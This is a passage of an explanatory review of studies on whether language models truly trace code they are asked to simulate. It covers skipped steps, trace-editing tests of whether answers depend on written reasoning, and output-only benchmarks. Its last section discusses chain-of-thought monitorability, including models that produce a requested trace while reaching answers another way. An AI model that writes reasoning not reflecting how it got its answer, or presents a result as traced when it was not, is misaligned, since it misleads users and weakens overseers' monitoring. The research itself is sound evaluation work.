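| Unverified reasoning | a plausible claim that the model didn't check | 99 | 7% |
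| Misread input | wrong contents or length | 97 | 7% |
| Control flow | wrong result for an "if" or loop condition | 89 | 6% |
| Built-in functions | wrong idea of what a Python function does | 55 | 4% |
| Hallucination | invented values or error messages | 34 | 2% |

Models that skipped statements often jumped straight to a result. In one example, Gemini left out some updates to a value inside a loop and got the wrong answer. Claude 4 Sonnet skipped statements most often, in 60 of its 437 labelled failures (14%), compared with 8% for DeepSeek-R1, 4% for Gemini and 3% for the OpenAI model.

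Some of the other classes also contain skipped work. On a program that builds a list, Claude calculated the even-numbered terms correctly up to position 28 and then made up large numbers for the rest, which the researchers counted as hallucination. OpenAI doesn't show the full chain of thought of its reasoning models, so the labels for its model presumably describe an explanation written for the user.

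The bigger problem is that the researchers checked the steps only in wrong answers, so a reply that left out most of the run counted as a success if its output was right. The four models gave more than 15,600 correct answers on valid inputs. If only 1% of those skipped necessary steps, they would outnumber the wrong answers that did.

In the study, computation errors rose from 191 on ordinary inputs to 479 on edge cases, which include some very large inputs. Skipping errors did not rise, with 59 on ordinary inputs and 54 on edge cases. This is some evidence against the idea that large inputs make these models skip more steps, but it is weak because other edge cases are tiny and the counts exclude correct answers with missing steps.

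### Long traces and short programs

*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) introduces TraceEval, a test in which the steps are the answer, so skipped steps can't go unnoticed. A language model added 15 to 25 print statements to each program to show its state as it runs, for example when it takes a branch or changes a variable. The model under test has to predict the whole printout, which can be up to 300 lines long.

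Claude Sonnet 4.5, without tools, predicted 5.6% of the printouts exactly, and Gemma-3-27b-it, an open Google model, predicted 0.4%. These figures are low partly because Gupta and colleagues selected tasks for difficulty. They started with about 94,000 candidates, removed unpredictable ones, and tried the rest on two smaller models, one of them at two effort settings. They dropped tasks on which every attempt scored below 5% on a measure of partial overlap, then kept the 75 hardest remaining tasks in each of 14 programming languages, 1,050 in all. Claude would probably do much better on a random sample.

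An exact match is also a strict standard. A model that got each line right 99% of the time would produce a perfect 300-line printout only about 5% of the time. But occasional slips can't fully explain Claude's results, because its partial score, the share of consecutive line pairs that match the real printout, was only 30.8%. Isolated mistakes in 1% of lines would have left that score at about 98%. Claude may have made early mistakes that spoiled the values on later lines, or left many lines out.

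The partial score could help separate these. It combines the share of the model's line pairs that are correct with the share of the real line pairs that the model wrote. If a model skipped parts of the run but traced the rest accurately, the first share would be high and the second low. Gupta and colleagues report only the combined figure, so skipping lowers a model's TraceEval score, but the score doesn't show how much the model skipped.

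One of the smaller models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, had the opposite problem to lazy execution. At high effort, its reasoning often filled all the available space and left no room for an answer. It scored 8.9% on partial overlap at that setting, compared with 17.0% at medium effort.

The results are very different for short programs. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) tested 13 models on 60 exam-style questions about small Python programs. Each question targets a common beginner's mistake, such as thinking that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and". Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 60 correctly when they could choose from a list of answers. Only 27 of the questions still made sense without the list, and each of these six models got at least 25 of them right. The weakest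 model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, got 50 of the 60 right with the list and 17 of the 27 without it.

Yeltekin and Bauer also asked the models to answer as a student with a particular misconception would, which is a bit like giving them altered rules for running the program. Opus 5 chose the student's answer 97% of the time, but Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for programming, did so only 45% of the time and usually gave the correct answer instead. Its reasoning began with the misconception and then switched to solving the problem normally. So a model can drop the prompt's procedure partway through for a more familiar one. The study graded answers and did not count how often models switched.

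These results are compatible, because errors too rare to matter much in a five-step program add up over a 300-line printout. Perfect scores on exam questions therefore don't reliably predict how the same models handle long runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 5.6% on TraceEval is also a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 trace ordinary code, because the tasks were selected for difficulty and the model is older than Opus 5 or GPT-5.6.

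### Asking for the steps

The simplest remedy is a firmer prompt. The Chain of Simulation (CoSm) prompt from La Malfa and colleagues follows the code with instructions to "Simulate the above program instruction by instruction", to give the trace at the end of each iteration, and to think step by step and reply with the function's output for a given input.

With CoSm, GPT-4 became more accurate on straight-line programs, including those where only some lines affect the answer, but less accurate on nested loops. (One sentence in the paper lists nested loops among both the gains and the losses, but a figure caption confirms the loss.) Llama-3-70B improved slightly on nested loops but not on straight-line code. On the altered versions of familiar algorithms, CoSm nearly always helped, but only a little.

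La Malfa and colleagues think GPT-4 did worse on nested loops because it had been relying on shortcuts there. In the three-loop program described earlier, a model that gets each of the 155 updates right 99.9% of the time would reach the correct answer only about 86% of the time, so giving up the shortcut could lower accuracy. Straight-line code has no comparable shortcut, so writing out the steps is more likely to help.

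CoSm also helped GPT-4 with a problem about two people exchanging goods. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 did better when the problem was in plain language than when it was in code. With CoSm, it did better on the code version than it had on either version with the ordinary prompt, and it was close to perfect for exchanges of medium length.

The paper reports accuracy for these tests, but not how many tokens the models wrote with CoSm or how many of their steps were correct. Fuller traces may explain the gains, but this is an inference. The paper also gives no CoSm results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the sorting routines, so it doesn't show whether firmer instructions would have made the model write out the steps it skipped on lists of 40 numbers.

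### Training on real traces

Training can change what a model writes more thoroughly than a prompt can, as Nye and colleagues showed with their scratchpads in 2021. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues used far more data in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (2025). They collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs automatically, and recorded more than 1.5 million runs. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the traces.

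They compared several formats. In one, the model writes the value of every variable after each line, as in the original scratchpad. In a compact version, it writes only the variables that have changed. In the third, which they call a dynamic scratchpad, the model sees the code and the current state and writes the state after the next line runs. The new state replaces the old one, and the process repeats until the function returns a value.

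With the dynamic scratchpad, the model can't jump straight to the answer, because each request is only for the next state. It also doesn't run out of room on a long execution, because the prompt no longer includes the earlier states. But the state has to contain everything the next step depends on. If a loop goes through the letters a, b, a, the current letter alone doesn't show whether the loop is at the beginning or the end, so the researchers added a counter.

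They tested the models on CruxEval, a set of short functions, and on slightly fewer than 100 functions with nested loops from another collection, MBPP. They scored the steps separately from the output. The figures are percentages:

| What the model writes | CruxEval, output correct | CruxEval, steps correct | Nested loops, output correct | Nested loops, steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 49.3 | – | 47.3 | – |
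| Every variable | 78.7 | 75.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Changed variables | 79.7 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| One line at a time | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Correct outputs nearly always came with correct steps, whereas in the 2021 experiment most of the correct outputs after the small round of training followed a trace with at least one error. So training on enough traces can make a model write the steps the program actually takes, at least on functions like these.

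Small mistakes still added up. Working one line at a time on CruxEval, the model predicted the next state correctly 96.3% of the time. Runs averaged about eight lines, and at that rate the model would get all eight predictions right about 74% of the time, close to the 73.3% it achieved. Most of the errors involved picking characters out of strings or basic string operations, which are hard for models that read text in tokens.

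The same approach worked for much longer runs on repetitive arithmetic. One test function counts the steps a Collatz sequence takes to reach 1, and another runs a four-bit binary counter. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tried nine inputs for each, four under 20 and five between 20 and 4,000.

| What the model writes | Collatz counts correct | Binary counter results correct |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
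| Every variable | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Changed variables | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| One line at a time | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The model that gave only the output got the Collatz count right only for the four small inputs, up to 18. The model working one line at a time was right even for 3,038, which took 619 correct predictions in a row. The binary counter took 14,055 correct predictions for the same input. A model must make no more than about one mistake in 20,000 steps to have an even chance of getting that far. Nine inputs are too few to measure how reliable the model is, and it failed on 2,620 in both tests, but such a long chain is very unlikely to be luck.

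### Skipping on purpose

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also trained a version that could jump up to 10 lines ahead. At each point it predicted the program's state after each of the next 10 lines and kept the prediction to which it gave the highest probability. This is one of the few direct tests of how skipping steps affects tracing.

| Test | Accuracy, one line at a time | Accuracy, with jumps | Average steps, one line at a time | Average steps, with jumps |
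|---|---|---|---|---|
| CruxEval | 73.3% | 60.8% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Nested loops | 73.1% | 43% | 73.8 | 15.4 |
| Collatz counts | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 271 | 106 |
| Binary counter | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 2,441 | 6 |

Jumping ahead saved more than half the steps on Collatz counts without reducing accuracy. On the binary counter, it left the model with only one correct answer out of nine, and the average of six steps there comes from that single input. When the researchers used the real states to pick out the correct predictions, the model could reach the right answer on all nine inputs for both functions, with an average of only 32 steps for Collatz. The model's own confidence didn't reliably indicate which steps it could safely skip.

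These jumps differ from lazy execution because the researchers built them into the method and the model still wrote down the state after each one. But they show that skipping steps hurts accuracy far more in some programs than in others, which fits the contrast between GPT-4's results on straight-line code and on nested loops.

### Rewarding correct outputs

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere first fine-tuned models on plain-language explanations of real traces. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The models received +1 for correctly predicting a program's output and −1 for a wrong prediction.

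The explanations alone raised accuracy on CruxEval from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The second stage also helped. Meta's CWM, which had already been trained on traces, correctly predicted the output of its own solutions to one set of competition problems 57.7% of the time. A version trained with the reward for output prediction reached 85.0%.

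These figures don't measure skipping. The reward depends only on the output, so a correct guess or a shortcut gets the same reward as a complete trace. The training explanations can also summarise long loops, so the models may have learned which steps to leave out as well as how to carry out the rest. Unlike Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, this team did not score the steps, so higher accuracy could come from better tracing, better shortcuts or both.

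The practical aim was to let a model check its own programs without running them. The model writes a solution, predicts its output on a few known tests, and fixes the code if the predicted output doesn't match the expected one. On the same set of competition problems, this raised the share solved from 60.8% to 63.2%. Checking with a real interpreter raised it to 65.3%, so simulation gave about half the benefit. Models without the special training scored worse when they used the procedure. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 10.6 points, and the researchers saw models predict outputs badly and ignore the feedback.

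### Running the code

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on comparing models with a real interpreter. Models solved each of 1,113 problems in two ways. The problems were of 40 types, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning. In the first way, the model reasoned in plain language and could not use code. In the second, it wrote a Python program and simulated it in text. The researchers then ran the same program in Python to get a third answer.

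| Models | Plain-language reasoning | Simulating the program | Running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six smaller or older models | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |

For the six models in the main test, running the program was 31.5 percentage points more accurate than simulating it. In 33.1% of cases only running it gave the right answer, and in 1.6% only simulating it did.

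The gap looks smaller for the two stronger models, which Tong and colleagues tested on 350 problems. But the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are unreliable because they cover only 158 simulated answers and 138 from the interpreter. The researchers probably couldn't read the rest automatically. Opus got 116 problems right by simulation and 107 by running the code. The comparison for GPT-5.4 is more complete, with 350 simulated answers and 324 from the interpreter.

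The six main models scored hardly any better when they wrote a program and simulated it than when they used no program. The study measured only accuracy, so its results can't show why. The models may have ignored their own code and solved the problems directly, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge may happen to some extent. Or they may have actually traced the code but made as many mistakes as they do when reasoning in words.

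The size of the gap is also limited evidence about tracing, because the interpreter could use libraries such as PuLP, which solves optimisation problems. A program can call a library to do the difficult part in one line, and the model can't trace the library's steps because it isn't shown that code. The gap was widest, at 53 points, on the hardest class of problems, where such libraries help most. Ten of the 40 problem types, including a group with some sorting tasks, scored 0% on all three methods. Python can easily sort a list, so the zeros probably come from a mismatch in the expected answer or its format, and those problem types can't be used to measure simulation.

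An interpreter can also help with individual steps. In a second experiment, Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 of the computation errors from their study and wrote a line of Python for each calculation the model had got wrong. They ran each line and gave the model the result, along with the correct part of its reasoning. This fixed 58% of the errors. In the other cases, the model sometimes failed to use the result or made a new mistake later. The researchers had already found the faulty step by hand, so a model that had to decide for itself when to use Python might fix fewer.

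Running a program reliably gives the right answer only if the program is correct. In *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4-Turbo wrote programs from problem descriptions to predict test outputs. When the program was correct, running it always gave the right output, while the model was right 86.7% of the time when it simulated an informal version of the algorithm instead. Running a program that contained a mistake gave the right output only 39.4% of the time. This problem doesn't arise when a user supplies the code and wants to know what it does, as in the sorting experiment, because the interpreter's output is then correct by definition. A few added print statements will also produce the trace.

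## Does a correct answer show that the model executed the code?

When GPT-3.5-Turbo returns 40 numbers in the right order, that doesn't show that it executed the code. "Executed the code" could mean that the model wrote down the program's real steps, or that its answer came from those steps. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can give a correct output without a correct trace, and it can also write a correct trace that it doesn't use to reach its answer.

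### A right answer without the right steps

On a task as familiar as sorting, a correct answer can even be evidence that the model did not execute the code. The illustrative model from earlier makes one mistake in 1,000 comparisons and can also sort directly with 90% accuracy. When it traces bubble sort, it gets 46% of 40-number lists right. If it traces half the lists and sorts the other half directly, a correct answer lowers the probability that it traced the code from 50% to 34%.

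The result reverses when direct answers are rarely right. If they were right only 5% of the time, 90% of the correct answers would come from tracing. A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence of tracing when the model is less likely to get it some other way.

Even a trace that matches the interpreter's doesn't show that the model used the trace to reach its answer. The model could have returned to the code to work out the answer, or settled on the answer before it began the trace. Researchers therefore edit traces to test whether the model uses them.

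### Changing one value in the trace

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, did this with short Python functions. Their worked example is:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For `f(3)`, the model writes a trace in which `x` is 3 and `y` is 4, and answers 8. The researchers then change the 4 to a 7 and put the trace back into the conversation as if the model had written it that way. The model must then give only the final answer. If it relies on the trace, it should double 7 and answer 14, but if it goes back to the code, it will answer 8 again.

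When a model's own trace was wrong, the researchers corrected it instead. In their example, a function converts "hi" to capitals and adds an exclamation mark, but the model's trace leaves the word in lower case. Correcting the trace should change the answer from "hi!" to "HI!".

Somov and colleagues ran the test on 788 functions from CRUXEval with 12 open models, including six sizes of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. The answer matched the edited trace in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. These are the results for half of the models, in percent:

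| Model | Correct answer, before editing | Answer matches own trace | Answer matches edited trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46 | 55 | 35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55 | 66 | 27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 71 | 74 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 32 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 60 | 47 |

The largest Qwen model was the most accurate and the most consistent with its own traces, but it followed edited traces least often. Anyone who saw only its unedited replies would have thought it used its traces the most. Somov and colleagues conclude that the stronger Qwen models can work out the answer directly from the function, so they don't need the trace. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.1 70B followed edits more often than the smaller Llama.

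The scores count only answers that match the edited trace. They don't show how many of the other answers repeated the original output, as the explanation predicts, and how many matched neither.

A second experiment gives the explanation some support. The models had to pass their trace to a tool, which worked out the result from it. Qwen3 14B got 36% of the functions right this way, compared with 51% when it gave the answer itself. If its traces were equally good in both conditions, at least 15% of its direct replies must have contained a correct answer that didn't follow from the trace. Some of the difference could also come from badly formatted tool requests.

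With the tool, the models' answers mostly followed the edited trace, and the gap between edited and unedited traces nearly disappeared. Somov and colleagues take this as confirmation that the Qwen models had been bypassing the trace and were capable of using it. But a model can pass this test just by copying the trace, so passing doesn't show that it could have calculated the new answer. In the paper's conclusion, which also covers three other kinds of task, the researchers describe the problem as "largely computational".

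### Is it wrong to ignore an edited trace?

The correct value of `f(3)` is 8, regardless of the trace. A careful person who noticed the 7 in the trace might well ignore it and give the right answer, and the standard prompt didn't warn the models that somebody might have changed the trace.

Somov and colleagues tried two prompts that told the models to trust the trace. The firmer one told them to treat it as the "ultimate truth", even against common sense. Qwen3 8B's answers still matched both its own trace and the edited one in only 30% of cases, the same as before, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 22% to 25%. So confusion about which source to trust doesn't seem to be the main problem. Training the models to prefer answers that followed the edits worked better, raising Qwen's figure to 37% and Llama's to 34%.

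A harder objection is that the edit may change how the model works. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it added three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed the 511 to 611 and checked whether the next sum became 641. On average across the steps, the model followed such edits 39.3% of the time. Even at the end, when it only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the edited number about half the time and the original one otherwise.

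Kang and colleagues then made the change inside the network instead of in the text. The model mostly followed the edit when they made it in layers 5 to 19, but mostly kept its original answer when they made it in earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers detect a number that doesn't fit, and that the model then draws on other parts of the text. They also forced the model to use the attention patterns from unedited runs, and it followed the changed number more often.

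So a model may use its written steps when they look right and ignore them when they look wrong. An editing test would then underestimate how much the model normally depends on its trace. The evidence comes from addition, mostly in one model, and nobody appears to have repeated the layer experiment on code. Still, this possibility means that Qwen3 235B's 17% can't be read as the share of ordinary answers that depend on the trace.

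A model's response to an edit also depends on whether it can keep writing. Kang and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b continue freely and labelled 60 of its replies by hand. The model pointed out and corrected the error in 44 replies, followed it to a wrong sum in two, and reached the correct sum in the other 14 by adding an unnecessary step or disregarding what it had written. The models in the code experiment could not write a correction because they had only the answer left to produce.

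### When the written steps matter

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that models depend more on their written reasoning when the task is harder for them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small open Google model, carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Without edits, its accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

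The researchers changed numbers in the mathematics and statements in the other sets. To check whether the kind of edit mattered, they also changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic from the hardest set, where the error carried through 64.5% of the time, and statements in the school mathematics, where it carried through only 6.5% of the time. The difficulty of the task evidently mattered much more than the kind of edit.

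A model that answers correctly in this test may still have relied on its written reasoning, because it could write new steps after the edited one and its answer might have depended on those. But if the pattern holds for code, a model's trace is weak evidence of how it got the answer when the program is easy, and better evidence when the program is hard. As models improve, more programs become easy for them, which would fit the results for the larger Qwen models.

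*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a 2026 study of the Tower of Hanoi, found that written reasoning did affect the answer. It tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on an adapted version of the puzzle, which both solved about 95% of the time at high reasoning effort. The models often checked their work as they went. The researchers corrected some wrong checks and corrupted some correct ones, which changed the accuracy of the final solutions. They also traced the checking to a small number of components inside the networks.

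This is good evidence that the reasoning contributed to the answer. But it only concerns the checks, and a model can depend on those without depending on every move it writes. The puzzle also requires the model to find a solution, whereas in code simulation the model is given the procedure.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) traced the flow of information inside models during multi-step arithmetic and concluded that the models compute their answers as they write. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that when a prompt contained a hint, the models' written reasoning affected their answers even if it didn't mention the hint.

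All of this is compatible with lazy execution. GPT-3.5-Turbo apparently had a good alternative to tracing for sorting, so it may not have used its traces of short lists to produce its answers either. Editing a trace could test this. Suppose a model traces bubble sort on a list that contains one 7 and no 8, and someone changes the 7 to an 8 in the list that the trace shows after the third pass. The final list will contain an 8 if the model continues from its trace, and a 7 if it sorts the original input.

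### What output scores measure

Many code benchmarks check only the output. One of the best known is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), the source of the functions in the editing test. It contains 800 Python functions of three to 13 lines, each with an input and its output. In one task the model predicts the output, and in the other it finds an input that produces a given output. The paper describes output prediction as "directly testing code execution ability".

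They have some grounds for this. Another model wrote the functions around randomly chosen Python operations, so most of them don't compute anything as recognisable as a sorted list. The functions are also short and need only easy arithmetic, so hard calculations alone shouldn't make a model fail.

Models can still get many of the answers right without writing any steps. In the experiment by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, the output-only version of Llama 3.1 8B got 49.3% of CRUXEval right, compared with 79.7% for the version that wrote out the changed variables. If one of the two versions were picked at random and gave a correct answer, the chance that it was the version that writes steps would rise from 50% to only 62%.

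Asking a model both to predict a function's output and to find an input that produces a given output can be more informative than asking only one of these questions. In one sample problem, the function removes any letters "a" from the end of a string, then any letters "e". For "xxxxaaee", the first operation does nothing, because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", the result of doing the operations in the opposite order. Yet when asked for an input that produces "xxxxaa", it correctly gave "xxxxaae".

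In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) built DexBench, a benchmark that pairs two tasks for each of 445 programs. The model first predicts which lines will run on a given input. It then has to change the input so that the program takes a branch it missed the first time. Across 13 models, doing well on one task didn't reliably mean getting both right, and larger models and reasoning models weren't always better.

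Requiring both answers makes lucky guesses less likely. It also makes memorising published outputs less useful, because any input that reaches the branch is correct. But the test doesn't check how many times each line runs. Bubble sort runs the same set of lines on almost any jumbled list, whether it has 10 numbers or 40, so a model could predict those lines correctly without working through any of the passes. Someone could also answer both questions by reading the conditions in the code. Consistent answers are good evidence that a model understands a program's branches, but weaker evidence that it executed the program.

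To measure execution, a benchmark would first need programs whose results are hard to get any other way. For example, a program could start with 2 and, in each of ten rounds, square the number, add 1 and take the remainder after division by 1,009. It would pass through 5, 26, 677, 244, 6, 37, 361, 161 and 697 before reaching 481. Recognising the type of program doesn't help much, and a random guess has about one chance in 1,000 of being right. The benchmark should also give the model the same arithmetic as separate questions, so that a mistake in squaring 697 doesn't look like a failure to follow the loop.

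To show that a model executed the code, a study would need to grade the written steps as well as the output. To claim that the answer came from those steps, it would also have to edit some of them, preferably in ways that don't look like obvious mistakes. It should also test each model with and without written steps. If accuracy is the same both ways, the correct answers don't show whether the model needs its trace.

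### Is skipping the steps a fault?

A programmer asked what bubble sort returns for [5, 2, 4, 1] will say [1, 2, 4, 5] without going through the six comparisons. Skipping the steps doesn't show that they fail to understand the code, since recognising what a program computes is a large part of understanding it and is often more useful than being able to recite the steps. Some compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the machine, take a similar shortcut when they replace a loop that adds up the numbers below n with a single formula.

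But a compiler makes the replacement only after establishing that the result will be the same, and a programmer would normally look for mistakes before trusting that a piece of code sorts. The altered programs discussed earlier suggest that models often don't check carefully enough.

This matters most to someone who asks for a simulation because they want to find a bug. Suppose each pass of a bubble sort stops one comparison too early. The program never touches the last number, so it turns [5, 2, 4, 1] into [2, 4, 5, 1]. If a model recognises a sort and answers [1, 2, 4, 5], it gives the output the programmer intended, and the bug goes unnoticed.

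Whether skipping steps is a fault therefore depends on the request. A bare list is fine for a user who only wants the numbers in order. But the sorting prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo to simulate the code and think step by step, so even a correct bare list ignored part of the instruction. It would be worse for a model to present a result as traced when it wasn't, because the user would then trust it for the wrong reason.

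No study appears to have found a model giving a false account of how it reached an answer about code. La Malfa and colleagues describe short outputs and correct answers, but no false statements about how the model got them. In the editing test by Somov and colleagues, the format did not allow such statements. The closest case is in the addition experiment, where gpt-oss-20b sometimes worked with the planted error and then gave the correct sum, with no mention that it had abandoned its own steps. That makes the written reasoning misleading, but researchers had already tampered with the text.

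The word "lazy" goes beyond the evidence, because it suggests that a model could do the work but prefers not to. The remark by La Malfa and colleagues that models "can decide" not to follow the prompt has the same problem. Nobody has shown that GPT-3.5-Turbo could have completed an accurate trace for 40 numbers, or that it left out the steps to save effort.

The word "lazy" also implies that more work would have been better, but more work made GPT-4's answers on nested loops worse. "Lazy execution" is a reasonable name for a pattern in the output, but it doesn't explain why the pattern occurs.

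### Steps that a model doesn't write down

A model that writes no trace may still have done intermediate work. Even the direct sorting methods described earlier require a network to compare numbers and count them before it writes anything. Newer models can do more of this unwritten work than GPT-3.5-Turbo could.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without a written chain of thought when the base model, the version before any later training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers try to reduce it in pretraining. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with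 perplexity and cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so allows more computation steps before each token.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. This could make a neat trace less informative, since a model might produce the requested format while getting the answer another way.

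If a current model answers 481 to the ten-round program without writing any steps, it has probably carried out something equivalent to the rounds internally. Researchers could estimate its limit by forbidding written steps and adding rounds until it starts to fail. If a model can manage only about 12 such rounds but also gives the correct result of a sorting routine with hundreds of dependent steps, it is much more likely to have used a shortcut for the sort than to have executed the routine internally.
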